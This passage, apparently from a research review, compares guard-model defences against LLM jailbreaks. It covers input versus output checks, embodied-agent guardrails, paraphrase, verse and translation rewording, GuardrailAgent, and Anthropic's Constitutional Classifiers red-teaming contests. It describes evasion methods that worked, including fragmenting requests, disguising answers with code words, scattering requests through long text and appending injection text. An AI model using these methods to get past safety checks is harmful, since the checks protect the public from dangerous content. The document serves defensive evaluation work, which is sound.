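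Attack success rate is a fairer basis for comparing the two positions, and WildGuard and GuardReasoner both let slightly fewer attacks succeed as input checks than as output checks. On Vicuna, the gap comes almost entirely from LLM-Fuzzer. Without that attack, the average success rate is 20.6% with WildGuard as an input check and 20.2% as an output check, and 17.0% and 15.6% with GuardReasoner. An input check may recognise the human templates behind LLM-Fuzzer's prompts, whereas an output check has to catch the harm in whatever response they produce. Output checks do better against DrAttack, which succeeds 33% of the time when WildGuard checks the prompt but only 9% when it checks the response. DrAttack splits a harmful request into fragments that look harmless separately, but the model's response puts the harmful content back together.

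A larger comparison also favours checking prompts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) examined 19 attacks and 15 defences, then tested the most promising defences against five representative attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. WildGuard reduced attack success by an average of 79.9% when it checked prompts and 70.8% when it checked responses.

Luo and Han's way of counting successes may explain part of this difference. They gave each attack between 5 and 80 attempts per harmful goal and counted the goal as achieved if any attempt worked. A guard model normally gives the same verdict for the same prompt. An output check receives a new response on each attempt, so repeating a prompt helps the attacker, much as a re-ask does. Real attackers can also retry, so this is a weakness of output checks in practice, but a test with one attempt per prompt would not reveal it.

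### False alarms

An output check should block fewer harmless prompts than an input check, because an alarming question often has a harmless answer. Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 harmless prompts written to look toxic. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of them when it read only the prompt, but fewer than 5% when it also read the response. The version of SelfDefend that searches the prompt for forbidden passages had the highest false positive rate, 22.1%. On 805 ordinary instructions, the highest rate was 8.3%.

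Checking the response alone may not produce this benefit. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested Jev, a model that answers a developer's yes-or-no question with a probability. They used it to protect a small Qwen model, to which they sent 720 plainly harmful prompts, none of them jailbreaks, and 250 harmless ones.

| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
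|---|---|---|
| No check | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Block prompts scoring 0.5 or more | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Block prompts scoring 0.9 or more | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| Block prompts scoring 0.9 or more, and review responses to those scoring 0.3 to 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.0% |

Raising the threshold cut refusals of harmless prompts from 10.8% (second row) to 1.6% (third row, which the researchers reconstructed from the recorded results). Adding output review then raised refusals to 4.0% (fourth row) and stopped only seven more answers to harmful prompts. The review blocked 13 responses, six of which were safe according to a manual check. One of those six answered a question about staging a massacre for a television show. Jev received the response without the question, so it could not identify the scene as fictional.

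### Delay and wasted computation

Rejecting an attack at the prompt is quicker. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) measured how long Llama Guard 2 took to reject attacks when placed before or after the model. Before the model, it took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. After the model, it took up to 8.8 seconds with Phi-3, 101.6 seconds for AutoDAN attacks on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and more than 334 seconds with a large Qwen model. Accuracy on harmless prompts was about 98% in both positions.

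Nearly all the extra time is spent generating the response, which a user with a harmless question has to wait for anyway. The savings are also small when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks, an input check that caught them all would reduce the main model's work by only 0.1%, but the check would have to run on every prompt. An input check can also be slower than an output check. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a system that checks both inputs and outputs, the input check took 6.8 seconds on average and the output check took 3.6.

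For a chatbot user, the bigger problem is that checking the complete response prevents the application from displaying text as the model writes it. As a compromise, the guard in *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each sentence while the main model writes the next one. The application holds back each sentence until the guard approves it, so the user waits a little at the start but should notice little delay afterwards.

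SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, averaged over five test sets. It also flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point, which is too many for most public chatbots. Checking sentence by sentence creates more chances for a false alarm, and the guard has to classify early sentences before the response is complete.

Cai and colleagues propose a different compromise, in which a very small model drafts 20 responses to the prompt and Llama Guard 2 checks them. If it flags more than 15% as unsafe, the application rejects the prompt before the main model runs. The process took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds and reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32% compared with checking the prompt alone. The reduction was 57% for GCG but less than 8% for AutoDAN. The method depends on jailbreaks written for a large model also working, at least occasionally, on a small one.

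### When the output is an action

Timing matters more when a model controls a machine. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested six guardrails for embodied agents, which are models that plan and carry out physical tasks. The paper shares several authors with the 2025 comparison. It ran the agents in a simulated house with 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones, such as starting a fire, and disguised the unsafe ones with five kinds of jailbreak.

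A guardrail could check the instruction, the agent's complete plan, or each action just before the agent carried it out. The table gives results for text-only guardrails with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner. "Harm done" is the share of unsafe instructions that led to the harmful outcome in the simulator.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Attacks let through | Harm done | Safe instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
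| None | Nothing | All | 41.9% | None |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Instruction | 40.3% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Plan | 48.3% | 20.2% | 18.4% |
| EMBGuard | Instruction | 32.1% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| EMBGuard | Plan | 40.3% | 18.2% | 26.8% |
| MADRA | Instruction | 47.9% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| RoboGuard | Plan | 92.7% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 79.9% | 31.6% | 3.7% |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 22.5% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

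Checking the plan with Llama Guard or EMBGuard was no better at preventing harm than checking the instruction, and it produced more false alarms. In the chatbot result, by contrast, seeing the response reduced false alarms. The researchers suggest that a list of low-level actions sounds more dangerous out of context than the request that led to it.

Adding the agent's camera view made both guards miss more attacks at both stages, perhaps because the images mostly showed ordinary household objects.

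RoboSafe allowed the least harm, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its checks on individual actions. With GPT-4o as the planner, it let through only 7.2% of attacks. But it also blocked 91% of safe instructions, almost the same rate at which it blocked attacks. A guardrail that blocked nine out of ten instructions at random would have let through about 10% of attacks. RoboSafe's results are therefore weak evidence for checking actions, and mainly show how readily it blocks instructions.

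RoboGuard let through 93% of attacks but still nearly halved the harm. The 93% may include attacks where it returned a risky plan to the planner for revision. For an agent, a safer plan can be more useful than a refusal because the user may still get part of the task done.

The main argument for checking the instruction is that the agent has not yet acted. With GPT-4o as the planner, Llama Guard stopped attacks within 2% to 6% of the time an unguarded agent would have spent on the same task. Checking the plan took 30% to 88% of that time, because the planner had to finish first. AgentSpec, which checks actions, took 51% to 115%, although its rules ran almost instantly, and the agent had already carried out part of the plan by the time it stepped in. Stopping an agent halfway through cooking may leave the stove on, while interrupting a chatbot only leaves its answer unfinished.

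### What output checks miss

Output checking works best when the forbidden content can be listed in full. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on an application whose output filter compared responses with the stored secrets. Persuasive wording in the prompt has no effect on such a filter. A developer can list an application's passwords but not every text that would help someone make a weapon, so an output check for harmful content in general has to rely on a learned judgment, as an input check does.

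An attacker can also ask the model to disguise its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an earlier Anthropic system in which the model replaced the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent words. The output classifier read only the response, which looked harmless without the prompt that explained the code. Other attacks got past the input classifier by scattering a harmful request through a long, innocent text, then got past the output classifier with a disguised answer. Anthropic's replacement reads the prompt and response together, as the later versions of WildGuard and Llama Guard did in the 2025 comparison.

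Disguising an answer lowers its quality, because the model has to both solve the problem and encode the result. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on a set of difficult science questions, using two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The second attack kept about two-thirds of the model's accuracy, so defenders cannot rely on the loss of quality for protection.

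Harm spread over several replies is harder to detect because each reply may be harmless on its own. An attacker can divide a forbidden task into ordinary questions, ask them separately and combine the answers later. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that this requires no jailbreak, since the model has no reason to refuse any of the questions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents 253 harmful agent tasks, each split into an average of six steps so that no single instruction reveals the harm. Input and output checks that look at one step at a time would both have trouble with these tasks. A check on the whole conversation has a better chance, unless the attacker uses several accounts.

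### Choosing where to check

The DrAttack results support the argument that an output check can judge harm however the prompt is worded, but the results as a whole don't show that output checks are generally better. Output checks still have to recognise the harm, and they do so no better than input checks on the Bengali prompts or X-Teaming's conversations.

The case for input checking is stronger for agents than for chatbots, because an application can hold back a chatbot's text until a check has finished but can't always undo an agent's action. The embodied-agent results suggest that checking early loses little protection, at least for the two guards tested as both input and output checks.

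Since the two kinds of check fail on different attacks, a developer who can run both probably should. Luo and Han combined Prompt Guard and a 20-billion-parameter guard model on the prompt with Llama Guard and WildGuard on the response. This reduced attack success by 94.6% on the two older models and added about half a second. On the newer GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the reductions were 92.3% and 96.1%. However, the combination wrongly flagged 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts chosen to be difficult, compared with 1.2% for Prompt Guard and WildGuard on the prompt alone. That prompt-only pair still reduced attack success by 90.4% and 84.8% on the two newer models, so the output checks may not be worth their false alarms in a low-risk application.

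These reductions may not last once attackers know which checks they face. Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well the attacks worked on unprotected models, and acknowledge that this method could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence.

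## Experiments that reword the attack

Most published tests use attacks written in advance, but a real attacker can reword a prompt after it is refused. Researchers have tried to reproduce this in two ways. In blind rewording, they change the prompts in a fixed way, such as turning prose into verse, and run each result through the detector once. This measures how well the detector handles the variety of ordinary language. In adaptive rewording, they test each new version against the detector and keep revising until one gets past it, which measures how well the detector holds up against an attacker who adapts to it.

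The PAIR and TAP attacks revise their prompts based on the target model's replies. If researchers run a detector only on the finished prompts, the attack has had no chance to revise them in response to the detector. A good score on such prompts therefore doesn't show what would happen if PAIR ran with the detector switched on.

Keeping the request constant is a particular difficulty in blind experiments. If the rewording softens or garbles the request, a changed verdict may be correct.

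### Verse

The most widely reported rewording experiment used poetry. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard safety test into verse, using the same instructions for each. They sent the prose and verse versions to 25 models. The prose prompts drew unsafe responses 8% of the time and the verse prompts 43%. Twenty poems that the researchers wrote themselves drew unsafe responses 62% of the time.

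The averages combine very different results for different developers. The rate rose from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models and from 9% to 66% for Google's, but only from 2% to 9% for OpenAI's and from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's. The models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The bar for counting a response as unsafe was also fairly low. The judges counted any compliant engagement with a harmful request, whereas Wang and colleagues counted only the most harmful and detailed responses.

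Bisconti and colleagues' poetry experiment tested models, not detectors. They used the providers' standard interfaces and default settings, and they list filtering systems among the things they did not assess. If a provider ran its own filter behind the interface, the results can't separate its effect from the model's refusals. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a reprinted New York Times report from May 2026, however, said poetry fooled 31 systems and presented the result as a failure of guardrails.

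The poetry result may understate the problem for small detectors. Within several model families, the smaller models resisted verse better, and the attack success rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 2.3% to 0.6%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may fail to interpret what a poem is requesting. That failure prevents a chatbot from giving a harmful answer, but it would lead a detector to pass the poem on to a larger model, which may interpret it correctly. Nobody has tested this on the same poems, so it remains a guess.

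### Altered spelling and informal language

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports a comparable experiment on guard models. The researchers altered 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests in eight ways. Seven change only the characters, for example by inserting symbols, switching capitals or writing Russian in Latin letters. The eighth rewrites the request in informal language. The researchers tested fifteen guard models, including their own HiveTraceGuard-Pro, on both the original and altered requests. The table shows six of the models.

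| Guard model | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, altered | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 22% | 41% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

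Twelve of the fifteen missed more harmful requests after the changes. The exceptions were three versions of Llama Guard, which missed fewer but flagged more harmless requests. Llama Guard 4 probably treats garbled text as suspicious, which can cause false alarms because ordinary users also produce it when they forget to switch their keyboard from English to Russian.

The table overstates the rise in false alarms because the original harmless requests include several thousand that the researchers did not alter. Of the 450 harmless requests they altered, HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 5% before the changes and 14% afterwards.

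Oblakov and colleagues also report the effect of each change on their own model separately. The model missed 4% of the original harmful requests, 5% in lower case, 7% in capitals and between 8% and 14% after the other changes to characters. After informal rewriting it missed 31%. The training data contained no informal rewrites, but it also contained no all-lower-case or all-capitals versions, and the model missed only slightly more of those than of the originals. New words seem to be harder for it than new spellings of the same words. Informal wording may make some requests sound less serious, so a few of the extra misses could be defensible.

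### Verdicts on paraphrases

A guard model can label a text and its paraphrase differently even when nobody is attacking it. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured this for two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. For each model answer, they generated a set of paraphrases and recorded whether at least one received a different label from the original. Because they reworded answers rather than users' prompts, the results are only indirect evidence about input checks.

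When a guard model had confidently labeled the original answer safe, a paraphrase changed the label in fewer than 1% of sets. For answers confidently labeled unsafe, the figure was 36% to 75%, depending on the model.

These rates are so high partly because a whole set counts as changed if any one of its paraphrases changes the label. If each of ten paraphrases independently had a 5% chance of changing the label, about 40% of sets would contain a change. This measure suits the case of an attacker who can try ten versions, but it overstates how often any one rewording works.

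The paraphrases also did not always preserve the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, an instruction to let nobody in becomes an instruction to prevent unauthorised access, and Llama Guard's safety score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. The second instruction means something different and does sound safer. A small language model wrote the paraphrases and chose which ones to keep. When Pinneri and Louizos compared its judgments with human ratings of other sentences, people had rated only 64% of the pairs it classified as equivalent as very similar. That share passed 90% only when they kept the model's most confident judgments. A language model asked to paraphrase a hateful sentence may also tone it down, which would help explain why so many labels moved from unsafe to safe.

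*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) avoids the argument about meaning by leaving the request unchanged and adding retrieved text around it, the kind an application looks up before calling its model. Input guard models changed their verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average (range 3% to 24%), and about 72% of those changes were from a correct verdict to a wrong one. A detector tested on bare prompts is therefore likely to give different results when deployed on prompts with documents attached.

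### Translation

Translation changes every word of a request but ideally keeps its meaning. It was once a very effective attack. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach in which translating English prompts into languages with little training data raised the success rate against a widely used model from under 1% to 79%.

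The effect of language is no longer so consistent. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme results, so part of the apparent effect of language came from prompts whose meaning had changed. Despite its title, the paper tests whether models refuse, not whether separate detectors work.

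Sabadin and colleagues tested detectors, including three multilingual guard models, on hateful statements that contain no slurs or insults and on harmless statements that resemble hate speech. Both kinds of statements appeared in eleven languages. Native speakers had written or checked them, so they are more natural than machine translations, but their content differs somewhat between languages.

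The larger version of Qwen3Guard missed 9% of the hateful statements in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters. PolyGuard missed 1%, 16% and 40%. PolyGuard's lower miss rates are less useful than they look, because it also flagged 57% to 69% of the harmless statements, depending on the language.

In English, the two models had AUCs of 0.84 and 0.87, so they usually scored a hateful statement above a harmless one. In Hindi written in Latin letters, both had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, so a different threshold would not solve the problem. Individual native speakers reached an accuracy of 0.92 on the same statements. Moving from the smallest guard model to the two larger ones raised the average AUC from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages but hardly changed it in Arabic or Hindi, so a developer can't assume that a bigger detector will close the gap.

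The test used hate speech rather than jailbreaks, so it fell outside these guard models' intended task of judging requests to a chatbot. The pattern still agrees with the Bengali results in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

### How GuardrailAgent looks for reworded attacks

One way to catch a reworded attack is to store a description of the method as well as examples of its wording. GuardrailAgent does this with three knowledge bases. The first holds about 2,400 jailbreak prompts from public collections. The second holds summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaking, each describing an attack strategy. The third holds about 900 responses from jailbroken models.

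A prompt goes first to the input agent, a language model with two tools. The first tool compares the prompt with the stored jailbreaks and computes a score from the three closest matches. If the score is high enough, the application refuses. Otherwise, the second tool checks whether the prompt fits any of the strategies described in the papers. A prompt that passes both checks goes to the main model. The output agent then checks the response. If the model has refused, the refusal goes to the user. If not, the agent compares the response with the stored harmful responses and blocks it if it is too similar to them.

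The databases grow in two ways. The software searches for new collections of jailbreaks and new papers at an interval the developer chooses, and adds what it finds. It also saves a prompt as a candidate for the database of known jailbreaks when the prompt gets past the input agent but the output agent blocks the response.

*GuardrailAgent* reports tests on 1,440 jailbreak prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model with weak safety training. The input agent caught 93.1% of them, compared with 67.6% for Llama Guard 4 and 53.5% for the early version of Prompt Guard at the same stage. GuardrailAgent's rate fell to 85.6% when Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the agents instead of GPT-4.1-mini.

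The prompts came from nine kinds of attack, and the detectors' results vary greatly by kind. The table below counts an attack as caught if either the input check or, where there is one, the output check flagged it.

| Attack | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 4 | GuardrailAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (fixed role-play template) | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| Devmode (fixed role-play template) | 100% | 65% | 100% |
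| AutoDAN (readable prompts from automated search) | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| GCG (gibberish suffixes) | 18% | 62% | 94% |
| Base64 (encoded requests) | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| TAP (prompts revised by a model) | 29% | 51% | 78% |
| PAIR (prompts revised by a model) | 34% | 67% | 76% |

Prompt Guard recognised every prompt from the two fixed templates but only about a third of those from PAIR. Its result on TAP is consistent with the 2025 comparison, where it let nearly all TAP prompts through. GuardrailAgent has the same weakness to a lesser degree. It caught an average of about 99% of the seven other kinds of attack, but about 77% of PAIR and TAP prompts. Its lead over Llama Guard 4 falls from 51 points on the AIM template to 9 on PAIR, so it loses most of its advantage if an attacker stops using templates.

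GuardrailAgent's databases also covered most of these methods already. Its second database includes the papers that introduced GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP. Its first contains prompts made with GCG and PAIR, as well as the collection of online jailbreaks to which the researchers attribute the AIM and Devmode templates. This overlap is legitimate because the databases are meant to cover known attacks, but it means the 93.1% was measured mostly on familiar methods.

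The false positive rate was 1.6% on 1,000 harmless prompts, against 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. This was an easy test, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to write legal and harmless instructions. One false alarm was a travel guide's request for a one-day itinerary for Rome, which the input agent matched to a stored "jailbreak" that also asked for a travel itinerary. The software collects its examples automatically, so mislabelled prompts in public datasets can lead it to block ordinary users.

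Running both agents on a prompt costs about $0.009, and nearly all harmless prompts go through both. At 100,000 prompts a day, the check would cost roughly $900 a day.

### Rewording until the lookup fails

The researchers then tested GuardrailAgent against rewording aimed at its lookup, which flags prompts that closely resemble stored jailbreaks. They had GPT-4o-mini replace words in the same 1,440 prompts with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds. After each round they measured the similarity to the stored jailbreaks, and they stopped as soon as it fell below the lookup's threshold for flagging a prompt.

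| | Original prompts | Prompts reworded with synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the similarity lookup | Not reported | 16.1% |
| Passed the whole input agent | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Drew a harmful response | 4.9% | 1.4% |

The reworded prompts did worse than the originals. *GuardrailAgent* suggests that replacing words to escape the lookup also damaged the features that made the jailbreaks work. The strategy check stopped most of the prompts that had escaped the lookup, and others no longer persuaded the model.

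This is encouraging, but the rewording had the wrong goal. The researchers chose synonyms to defeat the similarity lookup, which is only the first obstacle. They didn't favour versions that would also pass the strategy check, get past the output agent or still draw a harmful response. An attacker wants a prompt that does all of these and would discard any synonym that spoiled the attack.

An attacker could do better than 1.4% with little effort. The procedure seems to have reworded every prompt at least once, including those that would have passed unchanged. Someone who tried the original first and used synonyms only after a refusal would succeed with at least 4.9% of the prompts, and with up to 6.3% if no prompt succeeded in both its original and reworded forms.

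Replacing synonyms is also a mild kind of rewording, because it leaves the order and structure of the text mostly intact. That probably explains why the lookup still caught 84% of the prompts after up to 20 rounds of replacement. PAIR instead composes new prompts. The researchers found that the lookup was the more useful of the two tools against PAIR and TAP, so escaping it should matter most for these attacks, but the published result combines all nine kinds.

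A second test had more effect on the input agent, though it involved no revision. The researchers added standard prompt-injection texts to the end of the jailbreaks to try to make the agent report uncertainty. The most elaborate of the five texts reduced the detection rate from 93.1% to 85.9%, which doubled the share of missed prompts. *GuardrailAgent* attributes the fall to the extra text disturbing the match with known attacks, rather than to the agent obeying it, and describes the agent as robust. The distinction is useful for repairing the software, but the prompts got past the agent either way. It is unknown how many of them would have drawn a harmful response.

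### Rewording against the whole detector

Rewording can do much more damage when it is tailored to each detector's verdicts. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026) tested five detectors that screen prompts for image generators. The attack used paraphrasing models built on GPT-2 to change a prompt's style and searched for versions that each detector would misclassify as harmless. When it paraphrased 40% of the prompt, three of the five failed to detect harmful prompts in one dataset. The paper's own detector was the most robust. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the attack did not need an advanced model.

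In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used stronger adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with success rates above 90% for most of them. Infosecurity Magazine reported in March 2026 that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks had also steered language-model judges, which some detectors rely on, into approving forbidden content by changing the text the judges read.

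The results of adaptive tests depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. GuardrailAgent's 1.4% and the 90% in Nasr and colleagues' tests both come from experiments described as adaptive. The useful details in a detector developer's report of such a test are which part of the system the attacker could query, what the attacker was trying to achieve and how many attempts were allowed. A low success rate after 20 rounds of synonym substitution is mostly evidence about attacks of that strength.

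### How far retraining helps

The usual reply is to train the detector on the rewordings that worked. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks say this can cut the success rate of their attack on judges from about 99% to near zero. Infosecurity Magazine's account doesn't say how many acceptable texts the retrained judges blocked, or whether the researchers ran the attack again to search for new weaknesses in them. If they didn't, the near-zero rate may only mean that the judges had learned the old examples.

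An early version of Oblakov and colleagues' model missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout. Its training data included such requests, but the software that produced them converted a few letters differently from the software that produced the test. After the researchers corrected this, adjusted the mix of training examples and retrained the model, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. An attacker could deliberately introduce a similarly small mismatch.

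The final model also wrongly flags 26% of harmless requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout. Over six rounds of added data and one change of training method, false alarms on altered harmless requests tended to rise when the model missed fewer altered harmful requests, and vice versa. The researchers worked only with a small model of 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger one might reduce both kinds of error.

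Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give every paraphrase of an answer the same score, instead of adding more attacks. This needs no new labels, but someone has to choose the shared score. Using the average pushed the scores towards "safe", which made the labels more stable but lowered accuracy on a separate test by about one percentage point. A rule that usually leans towards the less safe scores in the set worked better. For the larger Llama Guard model, it reduced the average rate of changed labels from 45% to 25% and raised accuracy on the separate test from 72.5% to 74.5%.

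Pinneri and Louizos then tried styles that were absent from the training data, including legal jargon and pirate talk. Confident "unsafe" verdicts became more stable in all six models, but confident "safe" verdicts became less stable in three, so some users with an unusual style could face more false alarms. The researchers note that they studied natural variation, not attacks.

Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where models trained on a fixed set of attacks remained vulnerable to new ones. Training gave real protection only when the software searched for new attacks against the current version of the model at every step, and even then only against the kinds of attack it searched for. By that standard, adding last month's successful jailbreaks to a detector's training data is worthwhile maintenance, much like the weekly retraining that Piet and colleagues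 tested, but it doesn't prepare the detector for someone devising new attacks against it today.

GuardrailAgent's feedback loop does such maintenance quickly. Starting with empty databases and learning only from its own output agent, the system raised its detection rate at the prompt from 3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. It learned fixed templates almost at once, since one example resembles all the others, but learned much less about PAIR and TAP, whose prompts vary more.

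The loop can also learn only from attacks that the output agent catches. In a test using jailbreaks that had drawn harmful responses from the unprotected model, 13.7% got past the input agent, and the output agent caught 15.9% of those. At these rates, out of 1,000 such jailbreaks, about 137 would reach the model, and the output agent would catch about 22, which the software could store in its database. The other 115 would succeed without being stored, and the attacker could use the same wording again.

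## Expert red-teaming and deployed systems

Most of the rewording experiments relied on software or a fixed procedure. Skilled people can abandon an approach that isn't working, combine several, or attack a part of the system nobody thought to test. Security researchers call this red-teaming, and some AI companies pay for it through bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic has published detailed results from several bounty rounds on one family of detectors.

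### Written rules and synthetic training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two guard models that Anthropic trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Training starts from a constitution, a list of written rules for what to block (such as how to obtain restricted chemicals) and what to allow (such as school chemistry). The researchers consider the list of allowed content essential for limiting false alarms.

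A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests writes prompts to fit each rule, along with responses to them. Software then translates and paraphrases this material and rewrites it in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also prompt a model to invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and they add ordinary harmless prompts from contractors. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can revise the rules and generate new training data without collecting examples by hand.

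The input classifier is trained to block prompts that make harmful requests or try to set up a code with the model. It blocks codes because the output classifier checks only the response and might not recognize a coded one as harmful. After each token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete response will be harmful, and the application cuts the response off if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read a response as the model writes it. In an automated test of 10,000 attacks, the cut came too late to prevent a harmful answer about 1% of the time.

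### The contest

Anthropic ran its first large test through the bug-bounty company HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by a prototype of the classifiers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and encountered the classifiers at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000".

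Participants received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly every question about a dangerous subject. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports included qualifying answers to all ten questions, although nine included answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report included qualifying answers to more than five.

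Many of the best reports came from participants who exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was almost harmless, and others elicited very long answers that scored points because they covered so much. These partial successes may therefore have been less useful to a real attacker than their scores suggest.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the output classifier had correctly flagged the response. A fault in the surrounding software sent users up to 128 more tokens after the flag. A framework that only logs detections has a similar problem, because it doesn't block what it flags.

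The prototype was also far too strict to use, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A detector that blocks so many requests is much harder to get past than a usable one would be. The absence of a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that any version Anthropic could deploy would resist one.

Willison criticised the contest's goal, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues justify the goal on the grounds that someone without expertise would need accurate help with many steps and couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. Their argument is reasonable for a long weapons project but much weaker for a request where one answer is enough to do damage, such as a working piece of malware.

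The contest also gives some evidence of how much a check at the prompt helps. The researchers replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts against different set-ups. About 14% succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Most of the improvement came with the input classifier, but it was added first, so this doesn't show that it is better than the output classifier. The 14% rate was low partly because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions.

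### The later version and the public demonstration

The figures that Anthropic quotes most often come from a later version with smaller classifiers, rules that covered only chemical weapons, and a much longer list of allowed content. Anthropic tested this version with 10,000 jailbreak prompts it had generated, including some designed to get past classifiers, rather than with contest participants. The share of prompts that succeeded was 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them.

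Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to be statistically significant. The computation required rose by 23.7%. The narrow subject probably helped keep refusals down, because the false positive rate was about 1.74% when the researchers applied the improved method to the contest's broader rules. Refusals also rose more noticeably on harmless questions about chemistry.

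In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Anthropic's chart shows all 339 passing the first question, so the count apparently leaves out people who didn't pass it.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another participant's jailbreak to be borderline universal. The successful methods included encodings, role-play, innocent substitutes for sensitive words, and prompt injection, all known kinds of attack.

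| | Contest prototype | Later version | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Source of attacks | About 183 active participants | 10,000 generated prompts | 339 participants |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One universal jailbreak |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | 0.38 points more refused | Not reported |

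No single system achieved both the contest's result and the later version's refusal rate, so it would be wrong to combine them. Anthropic's own summaries can blur this distinction. For example, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* credits the first generation with the fall to 4.4% and adds that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, which matches the demonstration, not the original contest.

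The demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them. But a determined attacker could continue for more than a week.

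### Judging the prompt and response together

The attacks with scattered requests and disguised answers got past the 2025 system partly because it judged prompts and responses separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced its two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and response together. It first checks the prompt alone, as before, then keeps checking the growing response alongside the prompt as the model writes. A scattered request often becomes recognisable at this stage because the model has to reassemble the pieces to answer. The researchers needed no special training for this and simply gave an ordinary input classifier the response as well.

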